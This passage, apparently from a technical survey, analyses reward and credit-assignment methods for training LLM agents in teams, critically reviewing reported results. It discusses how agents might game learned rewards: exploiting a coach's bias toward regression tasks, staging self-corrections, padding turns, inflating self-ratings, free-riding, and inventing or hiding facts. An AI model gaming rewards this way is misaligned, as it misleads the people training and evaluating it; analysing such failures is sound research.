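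Cheng and colleagues also computed the two advantages separately and added them. They used step scores for all the training problems but supplied reference answers for only a tenth of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3%, compared with 48.3% when trained on the outcome alone with every reference answer. However, 4.5 of those 5 points come from one benchmark of 40 problems. The result for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, 47.6% against 43.8%, is more convincing because scores rose by similar amounts on four of the five benchmarks.

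### GVPO and the AppWorld results

A process reward doesn't need a learned scorer if the environment reports errors. In *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (GVPO), Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the error messages from the agent's code. They tested GVPO in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications in which an agent completes tasks by writing Python over many turns. Unit tests then check the final state of the applications.

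The outcome advantage A is the share of tests that an attempt passes minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation. A step is one piece of code that the agent runs. Dai and colleagues adjust A for each step:

- If the code runs without an error, the step keeps A.
- If the code fails and A is negative, the step gets 1.2 × A.
- If the code fails and A is 0, the step gets −0.2.
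- If the code fails and A is positive, the step gets 0.

With A = −0.5, a step that runs gets −0.5 and one that fails gets −0.6. With A = 0.5, they get 0.5 and 0. The agent still learns to avoid errors when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The rule never reinforces failing code, even when the error message contained useful information, and it can't detect code that runs but does the wrong thing. Trained agents looked up documentation in nearly half of their steps and had the lowest rate of failed code among the methods compared.

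AppWorld has two test sets, Test-Normal with 168 tasks and Test-Challenge with 417, some of which involve applications that do not appear in training. The first five rows of the table concern Qwen2.5-32B, and the figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.5 | 18.9 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 61.3 | 38.5 |
| LOOP, outcome only | 71.3 | 45.7 |
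| GVPO | 72.6 | 49.4 |
| TCPO | 74.4 | 49.9 |
| CANOPY, outcome only (Qwen3-14B) | 86.9 | 67.6 |

GVPO's 3.7-point lead over LOOP on Test-Challenge amounts to about 15 tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 47.2% for LOOP, which reduces the lead to 2.2 points, and lists equal scores for the two methods on Test-Normal. TCPO's further gains amount to about three tasks on Test-Normal and two on Test-Challenge.

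The larger gap between GVPO and GRPO has several causes. Replacing the factor of 1.2 with a fixed deduction lowered GVPO's Test-Challenge score to 39.8%, so the form of the correction matters. But the score also fell to 40.5% when Dai and colleagues used the same limit for increases and decreases in probability, a setting unrelated to step feedback.

CANOPY, the method of Pu and colleagues, has no process reward. An attempt earns 1 only if it passes every test. CANOPY samples 32 attempts per task, whereas GVPO samples eight. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. Reducing the group to eight lowered CANOPY's Test-Normal result by 16.4 points, although it also reduced the total training data. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead of complete success lowered the result by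 1.8 points.

The comparison with GVPO is not controlled, because CANOPY started from a newer model and allowed the agent more turns in the final test. It still suggests that step feedback helps partly by making up for small groups, in which all attempts at hard tasks fail. More attempts can provide the missing contrast between success and failure without a step scorer, but only if the agent can occasionally succeed, and each task then takes four times as many attempts.

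## Rewarding agents in discussions and pipelines

In a team, a message's effect on other agents often matters more than its quality. A wrong draft may contain the idea that leads a teammate to the right answer, and a badly prepared data file may not cause a crash until two agents later. Three training designs handle this differently. In MAPoRL, an agent's reward includes the scores of answers that come after its own. In MAPPA, a language model rates every action in its context. In CoSIR, a program calculates how much information each message gives the rest of the team about the right choice.

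### MAPoRL: a share in later answers

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, trained small language models to discuss questions over several turns. At each turn, every agent reads the earlier answers and writes its own, which a verifier scores. The majority answer at the last turn becomes the team's final answer. For school mathematics, the researchers trained the verifier on 7,463 GSM8K problems, using only the stored final answers.

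The reward for one agent's answer is a weighted average:

reward = (v + γ m₁ + γ² m₂ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Here v is the verifier's score for that answer, m₁ is the mean score of all the agents' answers one turn later, m₂ the mean two turns later, and so on to the last turn. The discount factor γ sets how much the later turns count.

In an example with two agents, two turns and no discounting (γ = 1), one agent's first answer scores 0.2, and the two answers at the next turn score 0.9 and 0.7. The later answers average 0.8, so the first answer's reward is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5. If it had scored 0.6 and the later answers 0.3 each, its reward would have been only 0.45. A poor draft that helps the team can therefore get a higher reward than a better one that doesn't. An answer at the last turn gets just its own score, because no answers follow it.

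The formula treats everything that comes later as if the earlier answer had contributed to it. In the example, the other agent's first answer also gets credit for the 0.8, even if nobody used it. Only over many discussions can training pick up which kinds of answer tend to precede good ones. (Removing an agent and rerunning the team would measure its influence more directly, at a higher cost.)

Park and colleagues train with PPO, which does not need matched inputs, so it doesn't matter that agents in a discussion read different histories.

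### Bonuses for revising and persuading

MAPoRL can add bonuses for two kinds of behaviour. The α bonuses depend on how an agent revises its own answer, and the β bonuses on how the majority changes after reading it:

| Change from one turn to the next | Depends on | If that was right | If that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer becomes right | Earlier majority of the others | +α₁ | +α₀ |
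| Agent's answer becomes wrong | Earlier majority of the others | −α₁ | −α₀ |
| Majority becomes right | Agent's earlier answer | +β₁ | +β₀ |
| Majority becomes wrong | Agent's earlier answer | −β₁ | −β₀ |

The training program adds an α bonus to an agent's revised answer and a β bonus to the earlier answer that may have influenced the other agents. An agent earns α₁ for accepting a correction from a majority that is right, and α₀ for reaching the right answer even though the majority is wrong. It earns β₁ when its answer is right and others then change their minds, and β₀ when its answer is wrong but the others then get the question right.

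The β₀ bonus could encourage agents to give wrong answers early in a discussion. The researchers tested one setting with β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0. In that setting, whenever the majority went from wrong to right, an agent whose earlier answer was wrong received 2 extra, and an agent whose earlier answer was right received no bonus. With verifier scores between 0 and 1, as in the example above, a right answer could not make up for the missing bonus unless it made the correction much more likely.

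The α bonuses had uneven effects. In two-turn discussions, setting α₁ to 2 lowered the rate at which agents gave up a right answer that the majority shared, from 5.3% to 2.7%. Setting α₀ to 2 left the corresponding cases with a wrong majority almost unchanged. Park and colleagues found a "relatively modest" gain from using all four bonuses in three-turn discussions, so the main improvement must come from the verifier's scores and the joint training.

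### What the discussion training changed

In the main experiment, two copies of Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, trained together over three turns. The test used three agents, three turns and 1,319 GSM8K problems. The table shows how answers changed from the turn before, in percent:

| Change | Untrained, turn 2 | Trained, turn 2 | Untrained, turn 3 | Trained, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
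| Right, stays right | 58.6 | 65.4 | 59.0 | 77.3 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 10.2 | 14.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Right, becomes wrong | 9.1 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 22.1 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 16.6 |

Training mostly taught the agents to keep correct answers during a discussion. The trained and untrained teams both started with 67.7% of their answers correct. At turn 2 the trained team was 10.9 percentage points ahead, and 6.8 of those points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. At turn 3 it corrected fewer wrong answers than the untrained team, partly because it had fewer left to correct, but it still finished at 80.9% against 63.9%.

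Training did not make the models better at mathematics. When they answered GSM8K questions without discussion, they got 60.4% and 61.1% right, compared with 60.9% before training. This control doesn't show how much they learned from teammates, since an agent that had only learned to recheck its own first draft would also improve over the turns of a discussion.

The skill carried over to other datasets. A team trained on ANLI, a set of difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, scored 0.720 on GSM8K at turn three, compared with 0.640 for the untrained team. Both teams started at 0.677, so nearly half of the 8-point gap came from discussion making the untrained team worse. In the other direction, training on GSM8K raised turn-three accuracy on ANLI from 0.468 to 0.507.

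Park and colleagues also tried to teach discussion by imitation. They had untrained models produce 12,800 discussions, kept the 1,280 that ended in the right answer and had the highest verifier scores, and fine-tuned the model on those. Accuracy fell to 0.578 at turn two and 0.525 at turn three, about 11 points below the untrained model each time. The table shows that 85% of the untrained team's right answers at turn two had already been right, so filtering for successful discussions leaves few corrections to imitate. That would explain a lack of progress better than a decline. The researchers leave open whether imitation needs more data or is the wrong method.

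### MAPPA: a coach for every action

In a discussion, every agent gives an answer at every turn, and the verifier can score each one. In a pipeline, most agents produce something else, such as a cleaned data file. MAPPA, Li and colleagues' method, therefore has its coach score every action from 0 to 10, where an action is one agent's turn and may include running code.

The coach can score actions without a reference answer. In the experiments, it received one only for the last agent's last action, and judged every other action by how helpful it seemed. One Problem Solver, asked to count the rectangles in a regular twelve-sided figure, had the right idea but added a false condition to it. It noticed the error, then dropped the whole idea and got stuck. The coach gave it the equivalent of 8 out of 10, praising the self-correction. The score may be fair to the reasoning, but an agent could also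 learn to stage such corrections.

The program divides each score by 10 and subtracts a small penalty for moving away from the original model. It then adds the agent's later rewards to those of its earlier actions:

Aₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_last

The sum includes the current reward rₜ; without it, an agent that acts only once would receive no reward. The sum covers only the same agent's actions, so the Verifier's success adds nothing to the Problem Solver's reward. The Solver gets credit for that success only if the coach predicts how useful the draft will be.

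Finally, REINFORCE++ normalises these sums over all agents together. A single attempt with invented scores, ignoring the small penalty, shows a side effect:

| Action | Coach's score | Sum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem Solver | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.93 |
| Code Executor, first | 0.4 | 1.9 | +1.63 |
| Code Executor, second | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.70 |
| Code Executor, third | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.70 |
| Verifier | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.70 |

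Training would discourage the Solver's good message and strongly encourage the Executor's weakest action, because two more actions follow it. This is mostly noise for the Solver and the Verifier, since all their messages have the same disadvantage and none is favoured over the others. But the Executor can take up to five turns, and every extra turn with a positive score raises the sum. In training, the share of its actions that ran code rose sharply for Qwen3-4B, though not for a smaller model. Li and colleagues interpret this as learning to use the tool more effectively, but a reward for taking more turns could also have contributed to the increase.

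### Results on mathematics and data science

The mathematics team trained on 512 problems from past AIME competitions. The tests used 30 problems from AIME 2025 and 32 from the somewhat easier AMC, with four attempts at each. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Test | Untrained | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC | 60.9 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME | 24.2 | 29.2 |
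| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 78.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 49.2 | 66.7 |

These are each test's best results from a single training run, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them this way may overstate performance. They evaluated the models every four updates, about 26 times in 106 updates. If chance moved each result by 3 points, which is plausible with 120 attempts, the best of 26 would on average be about 6 points too high. That is enough to account for the smaller model's 5.0-point gain on AIME, but not Qwen3-4B's 17.5-point gain. It is also enough to account for the gains of 3.9 and 5.8 points in a version where each agent saw only the previous agent's output.

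The paper compares the trained teams only with untrained ones, so even the large gains do not show that scoring each action is better than scoring the final answer.

The data science team had to complete prediction tasks from DSBench, a benchmark modelled on Kaggle competitions. A Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictive model, and an Analyst uses it to produce the final predictions. All three started as Qwen3-4B. They trained on 64 tasks, and the test had only 6, of which 4 were classification (predicting a category) and 2 regression (predicting a number). The number of successful attempts was:

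| Attempts | Untrained | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (16) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression (8) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All (24) | 12 | 16 | 14 |

The reported gain of 16.7 points, from 50.0% to 66.7%, thus amounts to four more successful attempts. The paper's claim that quality improved by up to 47% refers to the average error in regression, where a failed attempt counts as an error of 50%. Among successful attempts, the error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9%, so almost all of the improvement comes from two more attempts that ran to the end.

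Blame is easier to assign in pipelines than in most of the logs on which judges perform so poorly, because missing files leave a clear trace. Under the coach's instructions, a missing set of test features is the Data Engineer's fault and a missing model is the Modeler's. But the scoring scale in the same instructions works against this. Code that crashed because of an upstream failure gets 2 or 3 points, while code with errors gets 4 or 5. Taken literally, the scale penalizes the Analyst more for the Data Engineer's missing file than for its own bug, although the method is supposed to spare an agent that inherits a fault.

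### The coach's higher scores for regression

After epoch 11, classification success fell back to its starting level while regression held steady. Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the coach's scores and found that all three agents scored higher on regression tasks. The table gives the difference in points on the 10-point scale:

| Stage of training | Data Engineer | Modeler | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
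| Untrained | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.80 |
| Epoch 11 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Epoch 21 | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

They hypothesize that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference. The coach scored each action in isolation and had no record of its earlier scores, so it could not detect the imbalance.

Part of the difference may come from the coach's instructions, which cap the Analyst's score according to the quality of the predictions. A classifier that guesses at random has a ROC-AUC (a measure of how well it separates two categories) of 0.5, which limits its Analyst to 3 points. For regression, the cap depends on the typical error as a percentage of the range of values. If the values follow a bell curve that spans six standard deviations, a model that always predicts the average has an error of about 17%, and its Analyst can get up to 8 points. The caps do not apply to the other two agents,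 so they cannot explain the Data Engineer's widening difference.

It is less clear how the agents could have exploited the preference, since they did not choose their tasks. Normalising over the whole batch means that a mediocre action on a regression task can get a positive advantage while a good one on a classification task gets a negative one. But a constant bonus for one kind of task mostly adds noise, for the same reason that the Solver's constant disadvantage does, and does not steadily push the agents to neglect the other kind.

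The fall in classification may also be chance, since it amounts to two attempts out of 16. Successful classification runs were as accurate at epoch 21 as at epoch 11, but fewer runs finished. The Data Engineer's average score rose from 5.09 to 5.60 over the same period while the team's overall success fell, which is more worrying. With so few test tasks, this is only weak evidence of exploitation, but it is a reason to check a coach's scores by task type during training.

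### CoSIR: rewards for information

A coach has to estimate how useful a message will be. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoSIR, a method that makes a message's usefulness computable by training agents on a task in which a program has access to every relevant fact.

A team of two to four agents has to pick the best of four options. A table rates each option on five attributes as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1), and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings, so the agents have to share what they know and ask for what they lack. They write in ordinary language, and fixed rules and a Qwen3-8B model that does not change during training then extract the ratings and requests from each message.

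A second program calculates the probability that each option is best, given the ratings an agent has seen or heard. It considers all the ways in which the unknown cells could be filled in, without looking at their true values. The true answer comes in only afterwards, to measure how far the team still is from it. This measure is the team surprisal:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(right option, given what agent i knows)

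where the sum runs over all agents. A message is worth the amount by which it reduces Φ. If Agent 1 reports a rating that raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, each term falls from 2 to 1 and the message is worth two bits. A rating that everyone already knows is worth nothing.

The reward differs from this value in several ways. The program multiplies the value by 0.7, because in training each listener misses an ordinary message with a probability of 0.3, and it deducts 0.01 for every rating stated. It also checks whether the speaker had grounds for the statement. The rewards for single statements work out as follows:

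| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| True, known to the speaker, worth two bits | 1.39 |
| True, known to the speaker, but misleading for now | −0.01 |
| Faithful repetition of a teammate's false report | −0.01 |
| Invented, happens to help by two bits | −0.05 |
| Invented, harms by two bits | −1.45 |

The second row covers cases such as a poor rating for the option that is in fact best. Hearing it first lowers the probability of the right choice until the good ratings arrive. A penalty would teach agents to hide true but inconvenient facts, so the program sets the value to zero. The fourth row closes the opposite loophole, in which an agent guesses a rating that points to the right answer. (When a message contains several ratings, the program divides its value among them, in some cases with the Shapley method.)

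A question provides no information by itself, so the program scores it by how much a true reply would reduce surprisal, up to two bits. It lowers this score if the agent who holds the rating may not get another turn. The questioner receives the reward immediately, whether or not a reply comes. An agent that leaves an answerable question open loses 0.1 per turn.

Agents also have to use the information they receive. Each agent regularly reports, in private, its chosen option and its total for every option. The reward is the probability that the chosen option is best given the agent's evidence, plus the share of totals that it added up correctly. An agent whose evidence favours a wrong option therefore gets a higher reward for choosing that option than for guessing the right one, whereas MAPoRL would reward the lucky guess more.

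To compare messages, the current policy writes 16 candidates from the same situation. The program scores them all and continues with one chosen at random. The candidates share the same input, as in *Stronger-MAS*, but the random choice avoids giving later agents unusually good inputs.

Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven other collaboration tasks, including decisions based on facts divided among agents, questions whose answers require two documents, and mathematics in conversation. They also trained a version with the same games and starting models but a reward only for the team's final result. The average scores over the seven tasks, out of 100, were:

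| Model | Untrained | Final result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR improved all seven scores for all three models, although some gains were tiny, such as 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B on two-document questions. Its lead of about 3 points over the final-result reward is the best evidence among the three designs that scoring individual messages helps, because both versions trained in the same environment. However, CoSIR rewards correct totals and sensible private choices as well as the value of information, and the comparison does not separate these contributions.

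The agents' behaviour changed slightly in the intended direction. On HiddenBench, the task with divided facts, training raised the share of private facts that Qwen3-8B disclosed from 68.5% to 74.3%. Gemma's share rose from 9.9% to only 15.3%. In three of the tasks, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which an agent withheld information stayed at about 18.5%, although withholding is one of the main habits the training was meant to change.

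### What each design needs to know

The three designs differ most in how much they need to know about the right answer during training:

| Design | Knowledge needed | How the reward uses it |
|---|---|---|
| MAPoRL | Right final answers for a set of problems | They train the verifier, which then scores every answer |
| MAPPA | None in principle; in the experiments, the reference for the final action | The coach takes it into account for the last agent |
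| CoSIR | The right option, every rating, and which agent knows what | A program calculates the value of each statement and request |

MAPPA applies to the widest range of work, since its coach can rate a data file or a plan that has no reference answer. It also depends most on the judgement of one model. MAPoRL needs labels only for its verifier, which can then score answers to new questions. However, its bonuses require a right-or-wrong verdict on every answer, so they do not fit a pipeline in which most agents never give an answer.

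CoSIR needs far more knowledge than the other two, and only an artificial task can supply it. Chen and colleagues note that applying the same rewards to open-ended work would require another way to value information when nobody knows all the facts. Until one exists, CoSIR's usefulness depends on whether what agents learn from rating tables transfers to real tasks. Even within the game, the program calculates exactly what an ideal listener would conclude from a message, but the actual listener is a language model that may misread or ignore it. A statement can therefore receive its full reward of 1.39 without changing any teammate's choice.

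## Measuring each agent's contribution

CoSIR's program calculates what a message should be worth to an ideal listener. A more direct way to value a message, or a whole agent, is to run the team without it and see whether the result changes.

The simplest team reward gives every agent the same score regardless of its contribution, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a critic comments on a solver's draft before the solver finishes, but only ever writes "Looks good". If the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, the critic also earns a reward of 1 in those four. When GRPO compares the eight attempts as a group, it gives the critic's remark an advantage of +0.94 in the successful attempts and −0.94 in the failed ones. Researchers call it free-riding when an agent collects reward for its teammates' work.

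Over many attempts these advantages cancel out, so the shared reward doesn't train the critic to be idle. But it slows improvement, because successes and failures that the critic didn't cause obscure the effect of a useful comment. If the critic's first real comments spoil more answers than they fix, training will reinforce empty comments instead.

### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the success rate of a team made up of the agents in S. An agent's leave-one-out credit is the success rate of the full team minus that of the team without the agent. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, imagines the agents joining one at a time. It averages what an agent adds on joining over every possible order:

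φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not include agent *i*, and n is the number of agents. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before *i*.

Suppose that the solver alone succeeds 50% of the time, the critic alone never does, and the two together succeed 70% of the time:

| | Solver | Critic | Sum |
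|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shapley | (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6 | (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1 | 0.7 |

The leave-one-out credits add up to more than the team's result because the last 0.2 depends on both agents, and each gets full credit for it. The Shapley value splits that 0.2 between them. When agents are redundant, leave-one-out credits add up to less than the team's result. For example, two search agents might find the same fact, so that the team succeeds 70% of the time with one or both of them and never succeeds with neither. Each agent then gets a leave-one-out credit of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.35.

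The Shapley value takes more computation than leave-one-out credit, because a team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets, while leave-one-out credit needs only 11 versions of the team. It is also not obviously the better reward. Suppose training raises the solver's success rate alone to 70% but makes it worse at using criticism, so the team's success rate drops to 60%. The solver's Shapley value rises from 0.6 to 0.65 even though the team has got worse, while its leave-one-out credit falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Shapley values sum to the team's result, which is useful for dividing up a prize, but in training it matters more that an agent can't raise its own credit by lowering the team's success rate.

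### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply leave-one-out credit to a team of two. (They are a different group from MAPPA's developers.) A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. For each attempt by the team, their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the question alone. The Thinker's credit is

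Δ = team result − solo result

which is 1 if only the team succeeded, −1 if only the Solver alone did, and 0 if the two results match. The program then rescales Δ and normalises it within the group of attempts at the same question.

Removing the Solver in the same way would leave the team without an answer. The Solver's reward is therefore a weighted mix of the team's result and the Solver's result when working alone. The weight on the team's result is one half if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and rises as the Thinker's past contributions grow.

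Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce its noise. However, their proof compares CCPO with a reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. The Solver's true solo success rate is the same for every Thinker message on a given question, so subtracting the mean would cancel it, just as it cancels potential-based shaping, and leave only the chance variation in the solo results. Suppose four attempts have team results of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and solo results of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The first and fourth Thinker messages get the same credit, even though the first led to a right answer and the fourth to a wrong one, because the Solver happened to succeed alone on the first attempt and fail alone on the fourth. By this reasoning, the solo results should make the Thinker's training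 noisier, and any benefit would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the Solver's reward.

The results are mixed, which fits this view. With GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across all benchmarks, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. The differences on AMC23, which has 40 problems, ranged from −12.5 to +15 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a gain of 2.2 points on MATH500 is 11 problems. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares responses within a group, the differences on MATH500 were +1.4, −2.6 and −0.2 points.

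CCPO also requires more computation than a shared reward. Four team attempts contain eight messages, and the solo answers add four more. Li and colleagues did not give the shared reward this extra computation.

They also checked whether the trained Solver used the Thinker's message by removing the message at test time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 53.4% to 52.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, and from 77.6% to 76.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. All three Thinkers therefore contributed to accuracy, but the last two contributed very little.

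### Letting the agents rate each other

The same paper offers a cheaper method, SEPO, which needs no solo attempts. Each agent rates itself and its partner on a fixed scale. The program averages an agent's own rating with its partner's rating of it, and converts the two agents' averages into shares that add up to 1. The bonus is the agent's share minus its mean share over the group of attempts. The reward is

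- 1 + 0.2 × bonus, if the final answer is right
- −1 − 0.2 × bonus, if it is wrong

An agent with a share of 0.6, when its mean is 0.5, receives a reward of 1.02 after a success and −1.02 after a failure. A higher share therefore increases both credit and blame. Because the bonus stays between −1 and 1, a right answer always receives at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8.

The external result outweighs the ratings only when the group contains both successes and failures. If every attempt succeeds, the attempts differ only in their ratings, and normalising within the group makes those differences count as much as the difference between success and failure normally would. Also, if the ratings are part of the text that training reinforces, an agent that rates itself higher than usual gains on average whenever the team succeeds more than half of the time.

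SEPO's results are no clearer than CCPO's. Li and colleagues trained with GSPO in three settings, and neither method beat the shared reward in all three on average over five benchmarks, although they conclude that both outperformed it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the averages were 33.9% with the shared reward, 34.2% with CCPO and 32.9% with SEPO. For OLMo 3 7B, they were 60.1%, 59.7% and 60.3%, in the same order. A team that combined the two models averaged 58.0% with the shared reward, 60.4% with CCPO and 59.5% with SEPO, and the gains came mostly from AMC23.

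### Replacing a message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CoSIR, object in *The Trace Is the State* to removing agents at all. If the agent that writes the plan is removed, the Solver gets a prompt with a blank where the plan should be, which never happens in the agents' real work. The Solver's behaviour in that situation may reveal little about the plan's value, and taking more samples of it doesn't help.

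Their method, C3, replaces the message instead:

1. It runs the team and saves everything written before the message in question.
2. It has the same agent write several alternatives from that point.
3. The rest of the team continues from each alternative to the final answer, where a rule-based check scores it.
4. Each alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

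In training, a Reasoner wrote two plans for each problem, and an Actor wrote four solutions from each plan. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the other plan's. Suppose three of the four solutions from plan A succeed and one of the four from plan B does. Plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan B gets −0.5. The same eight results determine the Actor's credit. Each solution's result is compared with the average of the other three from the same plan, so a success from plan A gets 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33, while the only success from plan B gets +1. Under this scheme, an idle response from a critic would receive less credit than a useful comment sampled as an alternative.

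C3 continues from every candidate, whereas *Stronger-MAS* continues only from the best, so C3 can credit a message for an effect that appears several agents later.

The credit is correct on average if the saved record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results and any memory. A text record can't restore a website that has changed or an email that an agent has already sent. Chen and colleagues don't guarantee that the credit is correct on average for such tasks.

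#### How much the objection matters

Chen and colleagues measured the error from removing the Reasoner in a three-agent team on 150 MATH500 questions. They compared the team's average result when the Reasoner's message was normal and when it was empty. On the 52 questions where the choice of message seemed to matter most, the average difference was only +0.02, but half of the individual differences fell outside the range −0.08 to +0.19. With so few runs per question, much of that spread is probably due to chance.

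What Chen and colleagues call a bias is the Reasoner's leave-one-out credit on each question. It is an error only when the goal is to compare one message with others the agent could have written. As they note, it is the same for all of an agent's messages in one situation, so it doesn't change their order, and normalising within a group removes it. The objection therefore has little force against CCPO as a training signal, but it has more when a developer compares credit between agents or between situations.

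#### Noise in longer teams

C3's own weakness is random error. With n alternatives and B continuations divided equally among them, the variance of one credit is

σ² n² / (B (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of a single result. For the two plans above, with a success rate near 50%, σ² is 0.25 and the variance 0.125, a standard deviation of 0.35. The credit of +0.5 for plan A is thus less than one and a half standard deviations from zero.

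The formula contains no term for the number of agents, and the observed noise matched it to within 10% in teams with two to ten messages. However, the differences being measured shrink in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. The first agent in the longest chain only restates the problem, and nine others act after it, so it hardly matters which restatement it writes.

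For the chain of two, four continuations per message were enough for a fairly good ranking. That ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with one from 16 fresh continuations, while two 16-continuation rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A small network trained to predict the results from the text reached only 0.29. It was trained on only 400 situations, but using up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

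#### Results and token costs

Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner and Actor, both Qwen3-4B, with C3 and two alternatives. MAPPO uses a network that reads all the agents' inputs and estimates a baseline. MAGRPO gives every message in an attempt the same reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 under two limits on message length, and the tokens used for training under the longer one:

| Method | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit | Training tokens (millions) |
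|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | not reported | 88.5 | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 191.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 1.9 | 213.6 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 120.0 |

Under the short limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by an average of 8.3 points over five training runs, a lead far too large to be chance. But much of that lead may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens, because the untrained team already reached 88.5% with a longer limit. Under the longer limit, C3 improved on the untrained team by only 1.0 point on MATH500 and by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks. MAGRPO reached 89.0% in its run under that limit, then collapsed late in training. Each method had only one such run, so the collapse is not strong evidence against shared rewards.

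C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it samples several solutions from the same plan. Two plans with four solutions each require ten messages, whereas eight separate runs of a two-agent team require 16. In a team of three, C3 used 32% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues did not train a team with CCPO's reward, so the two papers' results don't show which method trains better.

### Credit for workers and critics

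In many deployed systems a planner hands out subtasks to workers, and most attempts involve a different set of workers. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a reward for such teams called SHARP. The planner and its workers share one policy, and the workers search the web or run Python. Each agent's reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score

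The tool score depends on whether the agent's tool calls were valid. To find a worker's marginal credit, the program hides the worker's report, has the team answer without it, and subtracts that result from the original one. The planner's marginal credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0.

Suppose the team answers correctly, one worker found the key fact, another found nothing useful, and every tool call was valid, giving a tool score of 1. The first worker receives a reward of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the second receives 0.9 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.0, so SHARP reduces the reward for free-riding but doesn't eliminate it. If a worker's report turned a right answer into a wrong one, that worker receives 0 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8.

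The paper describes the marginal credit as based on the Shapley value, but it computes leave-one-out credit, which has the same problem with redundancy. Two workers that find the same fact both get 0. After training, 13.0% of the worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, so more than 80% had zero credit. Some of those calls were surely wasted, but others may have duplicated a useful result.

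With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four benchmarks of web research and multi-step questions. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% and 14.05% are relative to the averages of several other methods, some untrained. SHARP beat the best of those methods, MATPO, by 1.75 points. MATPO trains a planner and workers on the team's result alone.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, accuracy was 47.0% without marginal credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both. The test set had 200 questions, so the full gain is about seven or eight questions. The reruns roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question, so with enough use, the savings could offset the extra training.

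#### Critics that build on earlier answers

When critics act after the team already has answers, leave-one-out credit costs nothing extra. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train three generators to answer a question and three critics to read those answers and write their own. The generators' accuracy is what the team achieves without critics. A critic's advantage is

A = 2 × (correct − generators' accuracy) + length reward

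where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the length reward, between −0.5 and 0.5, favours short correct answers. Leaving out the length reward, the advantages are:

| Generators correct | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | +2.00 | 0.00 |
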